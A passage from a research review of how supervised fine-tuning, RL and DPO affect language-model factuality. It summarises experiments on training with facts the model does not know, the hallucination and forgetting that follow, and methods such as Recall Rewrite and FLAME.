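So weighting external text by familiarity can make a model more factual without RL. But the near-tie between DFT and GRPO was on mathematics, and none of these factuality experiments included a model trained by RL on the same questions, so they can't show whether the weighting provides all of RL's advantage or only part.

### Two directions of KL divergence

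A related argument looks at the model's whole distribution of answers. The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which of them supplies the answers for the average. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, describe the two methods this way:

- SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), called forward KL. The average runs over the target's answers, which here are the demonstrations.
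- RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model minimises KL(model ‖ target), called reverse KL. The average runs over the model's own answers. The target is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

If the contractor always writes "Ada Brandt", forward KL equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that name. This is 6.2 at p = 0.002 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the model has to give the name some probability to keep forward KL low. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so an answer the model never writes adds nothing. It instead penalizes answers that the model writes but the target rarely gives, such as "Karl Meyer".

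The RL target is close to the contractor's answer even though the model doesn't know the fact. In the runs where Chen and colleagues used a penalty, β was 0.05, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Even if "Ada Brandt" starts with a probability of 0.002, the target gives it almost all the probability. The model fails to reach the target because it so rarely samples the name.

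Chen and colleagues used the two directions of KL divergence to explain why RL caused less forgetting than SFT in their experiments. Forward KL is usually expected to preserve more existing knowledge, because it spreads probability over everything in the target, whereas reverse KL can abandon one peak for another. They tested this expectation with a simulation in which bell curves represent knowledge. The target has an old peak for existing knowledge and a new one for the new task. The simulated model starts on the old peak and trains until its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

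When the simulated model was a single bell curve, the usual view held. Forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak, and reverse KL lost 0.70. A single curve can't reach the new peak without leaving the old one, but forward KL stretched the curve, so more of it still overlapped the old peak.

The result reversed when the simulated model had two bell curves, one on the old peak and a spare one elsewhere. Forward KL stretched the spare curve and moved probability from the old peak to cover the new peak, losing 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old peak largely intact.

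Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-curve case because it can give many kinds of answer. This is plausible, but the prediction then depends on the shape of the model's distribution and doesn't follow from reverse KL alone. The simulation also makes learning easier than a factual question would. A bell curve slopes everywhere, so even a sample far from the new peak shows which way to move. When the reward for a factual answer is 1 or 0, a wrong name doesn't show which name is right.

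SFT can also preserve old knowledge if its targets stay close to the model's own outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that in a toy task, SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs caused less forgetting than RL.

### What the weighting leaves out

The factor p describes one small step on one question, with a reward that only separates right from wrong. Many rewards also distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a false one, let c be the probability of a correct answer and a the probability of a refusal. The average reward is 2c + a − 1, so training follows:

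2c × ∇log c + a × ∇log a

Suppose c is 0.002 for the museum question and the model refuses one time in eight. Refusing then has a weight of 0.125 and the correct name only 0.004, so this RL mostly teaches the model to decline. Probability-weighted SFT on the contractor's answer can't teach that, because the dataset contains no refusals. With a reward of 1 or 0, by contrast, the negative scores that wrong answers get in a group make the updates less noisy but don't change the average gradient of p.

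This weighting also reinforces lucky guesses. A model that doesn't know whether the museum opened before 1950 may still say "yes" half the time. If "yes" is correct, p is 0.5, and RL reinforces the answer almost as if the model knew it. A reward of 1 or 0 encourages guessing on open questions too. If fifty founders seem equally plausible, a guess earns 0.02 on average and a refusal earns 0. If false answers earn −1 instead, the guess earns −0.96 on average, and refusing becomes the better choice.

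Finally, p changes during training. Each time RL reinforces a rare correct answer, the model becomes more likely to sample it again. In a simplified model where a single score determines p and both methods use the same step size, RL on average reward takes about 70 times as long as SFT to raise p from 0.002 to 0.5. RL spends nearly nine-tenths of that time reaching 0.02, then speeds up. A long training run can therefore achieve more than the small initial weight suggests, and in later experiments much of RL's gain came from rarely sampled answers. DFT also recalculates its weights during training, but it can only reinforce the text in its dataset. A model that keeps sampling may find a different route to the fact, such as first recalling the town's history, and RL can reinforce that route even though no contractor wrote it.

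## Supervised fine-tuning experiments that vary the share of unknown facts

SFT updates the model most on facts it barely knows, while RL hardly trains on them. This difference matters for factuality only if learning unknown facts makes a model hallucinate more. Researchers can test that without RL by varying the share of unknown facts in the SFT data.

### Deciding what a model knows

An experiment that varies the share of unknown facts needs a label for how well the model already knows each training fact. Gekhman and colleagues used the model's 170 answers to each question to sort facts into four categories, a scheme they call SLiCK. A "greedy" answer is one in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

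| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
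| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label was fairly reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Labels for single facts are noisier. When Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on an unchanged model in *Gradual Learning*, some facts switched category because the prompts and samples are random.

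SLiCK works for questions with one short answer. For the long answers in Open Assistant, Becker and colleagues use recall probes, which test each claim with five questions and two replies to each question. GPT-5 mini writes the questions and judges the replies.

Of the 39,853 claims in those answers that required knowledge, 8,199 (more than two per answer) were unknown to Qwen3-4B. One was a volunteer's correct statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's replies put the figure at 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

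The share of known claims is 79.4% under the standard rule, but it depends on the thresholds. It falls to 53.6% if a claim needs supporting replies to both attempts at three or more questions, and rises to 84.7% if contradictions don't count against a claim. Some claims also fail because of poor questions. A claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 failed even though nine of the ten replies gave the right year, because replies to three questions named the wrong city and the rule allows contradictions on only two. The probes also don't measure whether a claim is true. If a volunteer made a mistake and the model gave the correct answer, the mistake would count as an unknown claim, and removing it would make the training data more accurate as well as more familiar to the model.

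### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Gekhman and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether unknown facts cause hallucination. They built training sets that each had 6,142 questions and the same mix of 12 question types, such as where a person was born, and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They trained PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs, or passes over the data, and tested it on questions about other people and places, so the training sets didn't contain the answers. The model had no option to refuse, so nearly every wrong answer was a false statement.

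The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set would have made almost no difference at that point. With further training, the model learned the Unknown examples too, and its accuracy fell. After 50 epochs, models trained without the Unknown examples were more accurate than models trained with them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. The Unknown facts therefore did harm themselves, beyond taking the place of more useful examples.

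A straight line describes the relationship well. Let K and U be the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. Then:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

This formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and epochs. Learning an Unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact raises it. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 44% for a model that has learned an entirely known training set and about 29% for one that has learned an entirely Unknown set. The actual accuracy for the Unknown set was lower, at 25.8%.

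Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on those the original model knew best.

| Training facts | All questions, best epoch | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
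| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, though it had answered them correctly with every prompt before training. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, above even training on HighlyKnown facts, mainly because the model became better at other facts that it partly knew. With a reward of 1 or 0, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it automatically favours questions about such facts.

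Accuracy also fell on seven question types absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for, as Schulman had predicted.

They then tried a remedy close to the one Schulman proposed. In a training set where half the questions were Unknown, they replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". After 50 epochs, the model trained on the original answers was right on 39% of the test questions and wrong on 61%. The model trained on the relabelled set was right on 34%, wrong on 21% and declined to answer 44%.

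### How known examples limit the damage

The effect of unknown facts depends on more than their overall share. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented people to control exactly what a model knew. Through further pre-training, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and field of study of 2,000 invented people, and left another 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about half of the known people and tested it on the other half.

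One set of runs replaced all the examples for a single attribute, such as field of study, with examples about unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the test concerned people the model already knew. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on questions about real people and places.

Next, they replaced between 5% and 100% of the known examples for one attribute with unknown ones. When the remaining known examples stayed in the training set, accuracy declined gradually, then dropped sharply once unknown examples dominated. When they deleted the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. The harm from a given overall share of unknown facts can therefore depend on whether the model also sees familiar facts of the same kind.

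The order of training also mattered. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. It scored almost as well as a model trained only on known facts, and better than one trained on the same mixture in random order. The known examples at the end did not include the test answers, so they couldn't have retaught them. This suggests that the answers were still in the model's weights and that training on unknown facts had mainly made them harder to retrieve.

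### Interference or a habit of guessing

A model that hallucinates more after learning unknown facts may have picked up a habit of guessing, or it may have lost access to facts it already knew. Guy Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the basic experiment on open models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points lower with Unknown facts than without them.

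The damage was greater for facts the model knew less well. On MaybeKnown facts, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. The pattern reversed on WeaklyKnown facts, where accuracy fell to 4% or 5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts but was about 14% after training on the mixture. Leaving out unknown facts therefore protects what a model knows well but may not protect what it barely knows.

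Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes:

- **Learned guessing:** SFT rewards the model for answering whether or not it knows, so any unknown fact should do similar harm.
- **Limited capacity:** New facts push out old ones when storage runs short, so harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **Interference:** New facts disturb the model's internal representations of similar old ones, so harm should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble familiar ones.

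Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups used the same question wording and the same real country names as answers. The researchers also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows how similar the original model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, and how far accuracy on held-out facts fell from its peak.

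| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 new facts | Loss after 1 million new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points | 4 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points | not tested |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points | not tested |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points | 39 points |

The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Across all dataset sizes, random identifiers lowered the score by 0 to 4 points. Replacing the real country names in the answers with invented names or identifiers made little difference, so the harm depended on the subject of each fact.

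These results favour interference as the explanation. Every example with a random identifier also trains the model to answer a question whose answer it didn't know. If a general habit of guessing caused the loss, a million such examples should have done about as much harm as a million name-like ones. They also used some of the model's capacity, so a simple shortage of capacity doesn't explain the difference.

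Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector, and training on a new fact changes the scores of possible answers for an old subject as follows:

change in an answer's score = η × (effect on that answer) × (overlap between the new and old subjects' vectors)

Here η is the learning rate. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. The model gets Milan's location wrong once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy". Over M new facts with assorted answers, many of these changes cancel out, but the typical size of the remaining disturbance grows as √(M × average squared overlap). A hundred times as many facts therefore produces about ten times the disturbance. Correct answers with small leads are overtaken first, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown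 facts.

The formula does not fit all the numbers in the table. If the measured similarities are used as the overlaps, a million random identifiers should cause more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less (4 points, compared with 10.3). Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it explains the order of the four conditions better than the size of the losses.

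Two other studies also point towards interference. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people the models had already seen did not cause this collapse. A very simple network that only stored associations behaved similarly, so the collapse doesn't require a habit of answering questions. The language models also made confident false predictions about unfamiliar people during pre-training, as soon as they began to learn about individuals, so SFT was not needed to create that tendency.

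Dang and colleagues found that damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. When they trained a model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, its accuracy fell by 25.6% on that task, 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. They traced much of the damage to reduced attention to the name in the question. Zucchet and colleagues also found that similarity matters, but attention stayed stable in their models, and they located the problem in the layers that store facts.

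These results don't rule out learned guessing, which concerns questions the model can't answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model knew well and never let it refuse. A model could remember every real city and still become more willing to invent a location for a town it had never heard of. Random identifiers are also easy to tell apart from real names, so the model could learn to guess only when it sees one. If the guessing habit spread mainly to similar-looking questions, it would produce the same order of results as interference.

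### Learning unknown facts with less damage

If interference causes most of the loss on short questions, a developer may be able to prevent that loss without removing the unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then continued on the full mixture with a penalty for predictions that differed from the copy's. The model learned 93% of the Unknown facts, about as many as under ordinary SFT, but kept 91% accuracy on the held-out facts, compared with 78% under ordinary SFT. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less.

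The penalty is a KL divergence calculated on the training text, whereas InstructGPT's RL stage calculated its KL penalty on the model's own outputs. If an RL model trained with a KL penalty forgets less than an SFT model trained without one, some of the difference may come from the penalty rather than the training data or the reward.

Accuracy losses were also smaller on ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to just under 80% by the fifth epoch. The test had only 229 questions, so the final score was about six correct answers below the starting score. Interference from unknown facts is clear in experiments designed to produce it, but this result suggests that a short run on general instructions may cause little net loss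 of factual accuracy.

### Long answers and the option to refuse

Becker and colleagues studied a case that Kaplan's experiment left out, where a model writes at length and may refuse. Their Recall Rewrite method removes claims the model doesn't know from an Open Assistant answer, and substitutes a refusal if too little remains to be useful. For example, one volunteer had correctly identified some lyrics as coming from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but Qwen3-4B attributed them to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten replies, so the method replaced the volunteer's answer with a refusal.

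Refusals replaced 302 of the 3,467 answers, not always for good reason. Seven of the replaced answers had no unknown claim to remove, and nearly a third contained code. The resulting model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

Refusals accounted for most of Recall Rewrite's gain in biography FActScore, but the biographies the model did write were also more accurate. For the 248 people whom both models wrote about, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. Recall Rewrite made fewer claims of both kinds, but false claims fell more, so the true share rose from about 49% to 56%.

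Because Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims and adds refusals at the same time, this comparison can't separate their effects. Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test with three training sets that used the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 full answers and 302 refusals, but the share of known claims among those that required knowledge differed. In the table, the number of unsupported claims and the score without refusals are calculated from the other figures.

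| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore | Answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 69.9 | 47 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 38.7 | 37 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 38.4 | 38 |

The model trained only on known claims made less than half as many unsupported claims as either of the others. Most of its lead in FActScore comes from refusals. It still leads by about 10 points when refusals are excluded, but that comparison covers a different group of people for this model, who were probably easier to write about. On WildHalu, the scores were 86.1, 80.4 and 79.5.

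Surprisingly, the 50% model did no better than the 0% model, partly because their training sets were more alike than you would expect from the percentages. If an answer has six known claims and two unknown ones, the 0% version keeps only the two unknown claims, and the 50% version keeps those two and adds two known ones. Unknown claims were usually the minority, so both sets contained similar numbers of them, and the sets differed by only 1.2 claims per answer overall.

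Mixing known and unknown claims within each answer may also have made it harder for the model to learn when to refuse. In the 100% set, the full answers are ones the model could have generated itself, and the refusals are mostly for questions where it lacks some of the knowledge. In the other two sets, the full answers also contain unknown facts, so missing knowledge no longer distinguishes the questions the model should refuse. In Gekhman's half-Unknown training set, by contrast, half of the examples were entirely familiar.

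Becker and colleagues did not test a share between 50% and 100%, but a related experiment suggests that even a few unknown claims can matter. With the number of training refusals fixed at 100, they loosened the filter to keep 84.7% of the claims that required knowledge, up from 79.4%. The model then refused 38 biographies instead of 66, and its FActScore fell from 49.7 to 42.9.

In the same experiment, the model learned to refuse often only when it trained on enough refusals and the remaining answers stayed within its knowledge. With the standard filter and all 302 refusals, it declined to write 252 biographies. With 100 refusals, it declined 66. The 0% model also trained on 302 refusals but declined only 4.

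The experiment did not control the number of claims per training answer, which fell from 16.5 in the 100% set to 12.6 in the 0% set. This probably doesn't explain why the 100% model did best. It trained on the most detailed answers but wrote the shortest biographies, with about 18 checkable claims each, compared with 22 for the 50% model and 19 for the 0% model. The difference could still hide some harm at 0%, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to add doubtful details. Becker and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset, so small differences between the 50% and 0% results mean little.

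The best evidence for learned guessing comes from UnknownBench, a test that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no answer, including some about invented concepts. A model can't have forgotten a fact about something that doesn't exist, so interference with old facts does not readily explain a false answer about it. The model refused 43.9% of the unanswerable questions about invented concepts after ordinary SFT and 66.3% after Recall Rewrite. In the test with a fixed number of refusals, the 100% model again best balanced refusing unanswerable questions with answering the rest. The 50% and 0% models were about as likely as the ordinary SFT model to answer questions about things that don't exist.

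Some of this improvement was indiscriminate, because Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse more questions that it should have answered. Even so, the results support a long-answer version of Schulman's argument, in which training on unknown claims makes a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know. They also fit a 2024 finding by Katie Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its training data were answered.

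## Experiments that swap the source of the answers and keep the method

The most direct way to separate the effect of the training text from that of the method is to train a model with each method twice, once on its own outputs and once on external text. With two methods, this gives four results, which show how much of a gap in factuality is due to the text and how much is due to the method.

### A pilot with two sources and two methods

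Lin and colleagues ran this experiment as a pilot for FLAME, their method of replacing human-written answers to factual prompts with the model's own. They trained Llama-2 7B, a pre-trained model with 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and another 183 for testing. A larger chat model, Llama-2-Chat 70B, wrote example biographies of five of the 500. Llama-2 7B then wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495, 4,950 in all, with those examples in the prompt.

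Lin and colleagues then had the same model write a second set of answers with ten Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The model, rather than humans, wrote both sets, so their style should be similar. The main difference is that the second set contains facts from the passages that the model may not know. The second set should also be more accurate. On the test people, Llama-2 7B had a FActScore of 39.1 before training and 55.4 when given passages.

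For SFT, Lin and colleagues trained on one set or the other. For DPO on own text, they compared the ten biographies of each person with one another and preferred the one with the higher FActScore in each pair. For the other DPO run, the preferred biography was retrieval-assisted and the rejected one was the model's own. They tested all four models without passages, and the FActScores were:

| Training text | SFT | DPO |
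|---|---|---|
| Own text | 37.9 | 41.6 |
| Retrieval-assisted text (for DPO, the preferred answers only) | 35.7 | 23.5 |

SFT on the more accurate text produced the less accurate model. Both SFT models wrote about 13.5 correct facts per biography, but the one trained on retrieval-assisted text wrote 23.7 false facts, compared with 21.8 for the other. DPO towards retrieval-assisted text did much more harm, producing a model that wrote 34.9 false facts per biography and only 12.7 correct ones.

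### Two ways to divide the same gap

Someone who compared only SFT on external text (35.7) with DPO on own text (41.6) might credit DPO with the whole difference of 5.9 points. To divide that difference between text and method, we can change one of them first and then the other. The answer depends on the order:

| Order | Effect of the text | Effect of the method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the text, then the method | +2.2 | +3.7 | +5.9 |
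| Change the method, then the text | +18.1 | −12.2 | +5.9 |

In the first row the text accounts for 37% of the gap. In the second it accounts for 307%, and DPO for minus 207%.

The rows differ because the effect of DPO depends on the training text. DPO raised the score by 3.7 points on own text and lowered it by 12.2 when the preferred answers were retrieval-assisted. The difference between those two effects, 15.9 points, is the interaction. Subtracting the effect of the text under SFT from its effect under DPO gives the same number (18.1 − 2.2). With no interaction, both orders would give the same answer. The interaction is almost three times as large as the gap we wanted to divide.

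Averaging the two orders, a standard fix known as the Shapley value, attributes about 10.2 points to the text and −4.3 to the method. But DPO did not lower the score by 4.3 points on either kind of text, so the average matches neither observed effect, and there is no single share to report. In this setting, switching to the model's own text would gain 2.2 points for a developer already committed to SFT and 18.1 for one committed to DPO.

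### What else separated the preference pairs

The 18.1 points also can't be attributed to the text alone, because the two DPO runs differ in how Lin and colleagues built the pairs. A fact-checker chose the preferred answer in every own-text pair, so those pairs carried information about which of the model's claims were true. Neither the retrieval-assisted pairs nor the own text used for SFT had such a check, and the SFT text included all ten biographies of each person, good and bad. Some of DPO's 3.7-point gain on own text may therefore come from the fact-checking, and SFT on only the best-scoring biographies might have produced a similar gain.

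Choosing a model's own answers by factuality can also introduce a difference in length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that the more factual answers in such pairs tend to be shorter, and that training on them with DPO therefore leads to much shorter answers. The pilot showed no sign of this, as the DPO model trained on its own pairs wrote about 36 facts per biography and the matching SFT model wrote about 35.

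In the retrieval-assisted pairs, the source of an answer always determined whether it was preferred. DPO can respond to any difference between the two sources, not just truth. In the museum example, the preferred answer would name Ada Brandt and give a date, and the rejected one might be vague or name Karl Meyer. A model without the passages can't determine which name is right, but it can learn to state more names and dates. The results fit this explanation. The retrieval-assisted DPO model wrote about 48 facts per biography, against 37 for the matching SFT model, and all the extra facts were false.

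Pairing answers from different sources may itself be harmful, even where factuality is not the issue. *InCo-DPO* (2025), a study of general instruction-following, took every preferred answer from a stronger model and every rejected one from the model in training, and dropped any pair in which the stronger model's answer had the lower reward. Training on these pairs still did worse than training on only the model's own answers.

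The comparison has two further problems. Lin and colleagues compare the retrieval-assisted DPO model with its "SFT counterpart", which suggests that each DPO model started from the SFT model trained on the same source. If so, the DPO models inherited a difference of about 2 points, which is small next to 18.1. More importantly, DPO is only a stand-in for RL here. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the training did not penalise the false facts that the model began to add. On-policy RL with a fact-checking reward would have scored those new answers and made them less likely.

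### When external text supplies facts the model can check

Models that describe images offer a useful contrast, because the image contains the facts they need. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4V correct descriptions written by two versions of LLaVA-1.5. They argue that DPO can't learn from corrections the model would almost never write itself, so SFT on the corrections should come first to make the model likely to write them. The table shows the share of descriptions with a hallucination on AMBER, a test with about 1,000 images.

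| Training on corrected text | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Running SFT before DPO roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because SFT also worked well without DPO. In the 7B model, SFT alone reduced the rate by 11.5 points, DPO alone by 12.1, and both together by 23.1, about the sum of their separate effects. The combined reduction exceeded the sum only in the 13B model, by 4.3 points.

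External text helped in every row, which is the more telling result for factuality. The text was improbable, but it described things the model could see in the image. In the biography pilot, external text described things the model could not look up at test time, and it did harm under both methods. This fits the view that the harm comes more from unknown facts than from unfamiliar wording, though the tasks differ in too many ways to settle the question.

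Two other studies kept DPO fixed and changed the source of the training text, but tested tasks outside factuality. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on preference data for cross-lingual tasks. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own text. When it was trained on text from a different, 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own text helps mostly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference in open-ended writing. Neither result shows whether the model would make fewer false claims.

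### Replacing human-written answers

For the full version of FLAME, Lin and colleagues used Llama-2 70B to compare training on the model's own text with training on human-written answers to 3,200 Open Assistant prompts. The model classified 1,013 of these prompts as needing facts. For each of those, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answer with ten answers sampled from the pre-trained model, which was given five similar prompts and their human answers as examples. The other 2,187 prompts, such as requests for stories, kept their human answers.

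Two other groups repeated this SFT step. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME at the same model size, and Becker and colleagues applied it to the small model Qwen3-4B. The table gives biography FActScores. Each group used its own fact-checking set-up, so only the differences within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model size | SFT on human answers | SFT with own answers to factual prompts | Difference |
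|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 70 billion | 44.7 | 49.5 | +4.8 |
| Amatya and colleagues | 70 billion | 53.9 | 54.6 | +0.7 |
| Becker and colleagues | 4 billion | 34.1 | 33.4 | −0.7 |

So the gain shrank to almost nothing in one repetition and disappeared in the other. In the original experiment, it was 2.8 points on factual questions from AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test, but −0.2 on FAVA, a mixed set of questions that require knowledge. These results come mostly from single training runs, and none of the three biography results is strong enough to outweigh the other two.

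Where the gain appeared, most of it came from writing fewer facts. After SFT on human answers, Llama-2 70B wrote 21.1 correct and 26.8 false facts per biography. With its own answers in the training data, it wrote 19.9 correct and 19.5 false ones. It lost about one correct fact for every six false ones it avoided, which most readers would accept. Before any fine-tuning, with example biographies in the prompt, it scored 53.1, so SFT on its own answers reduced the damage but did not improve on the original model.

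Lin and colleagues then applied DPO to both SFT models, using pairs that each SFT model had written itself. Some pairs rewarded helpfulness and others factuality. This gives a second two-by-two comparison:

| Answers to factual prompts in SFT | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Own | 49.5 | 47.9 |

The gap between SFT on human answers and the full FLAME recipe is 3.2 points. Changing the SFT text first adds 4.8 points, and applying DPO then subtracts 1.6. Applying DPO first adds 0.2 points, and changing the text then adds 3.0. In either order, the change of text accounts for nearly all of the gap or more than all of it. The interaction is only 1.8 points, probably because every preference pair now consisted of the model's own text, so DPO never pushed the model towards answers written with documents in view.

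This is the best evidence for the idea that the data explains the advantage, but it depends on the 4.8-point SFT gain that Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce. In their version, the full recipe scored 54.2, only 0.3 above SFT on human answers. They did confirm that FLAME is more factual than ordinary SFT followed by DPO for helpfulness alone, but by 2.6 points rather than the original 5.6. Their FLAME model was also less helpful than that ordinary model, winning only 37.7% of comparisons with it on AlpacaEval, where Lin and colleagues had reported 51.2%.

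### Own text is full of inventions

A model's own answers also contain guesses, many of them false. In the biographies Lin and colleagues evaluated, about 60% of the claims Llama-2 7B made before fine-tuning were false, as were about 47% of those from Llama-2 70B. The volunteers' answers contained many facts that Qwen3-4B did not know, but the answers were mostly true. Replacing them with the model's own samples swaps true facts it doesn't know for false guesses.

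Training a model on a fact it invented may have much the same effect as training it on a fact it doesn't know. If SFT trains the model to repeat its own guess that Karl Meyer founded the museum, it encourages the habit Schulman warned about, even though no contractor wrote the answer.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect much improvement. If the training answers y are random samples from the model itself, the average SFT update is:

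Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. SFT on a model's own unselected text therefore tends, on average, to make the model neither better nor worse. The cancellation is not exact in practice, since developers use a limited set of samples, train on it several times and sample with examples in the prompt. But the argument fits the pilot, where Llama-2 7B scored 39.1 before SFT on its own text and 37.9 after. On this argument, unselected own text can at most avoid damage that external text would have done, so replacing human-written answers gains little if they do little damage in a short training run.

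Becker and colleagues tested whether filtering helps. Their Evidence Rewrite method starts from Qwen3-4B's own answers and removes the claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then writes up the remaining claims. In the full version, Qwen3-4B first expands its answer so that more is left after filtering. The table compares Evidence Rewrite with the methods that start from human-written answers. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures.

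| Training answers | Claims kept | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | all | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| Own (FLAME) | all | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Own | supported by Wikipedia | 14 | 2,453 | about 4,000 | 37.8% | 79.2% |
| Own, expanded first | supported by Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
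| Human | probable under the model | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Human | recalled by the model | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Without a filter, training on the model's own text produced slightly more false claims than training on human text, and no more correct ones. Removing the unsupported claims from the model's text reversed that result, which supports the view that invented claims had cancelled out any benefit. But shorter answers explain some of the improvement. The model wrote about 13 to 18 claims per biography after fact-checked training, compared with 30 after FLAME.

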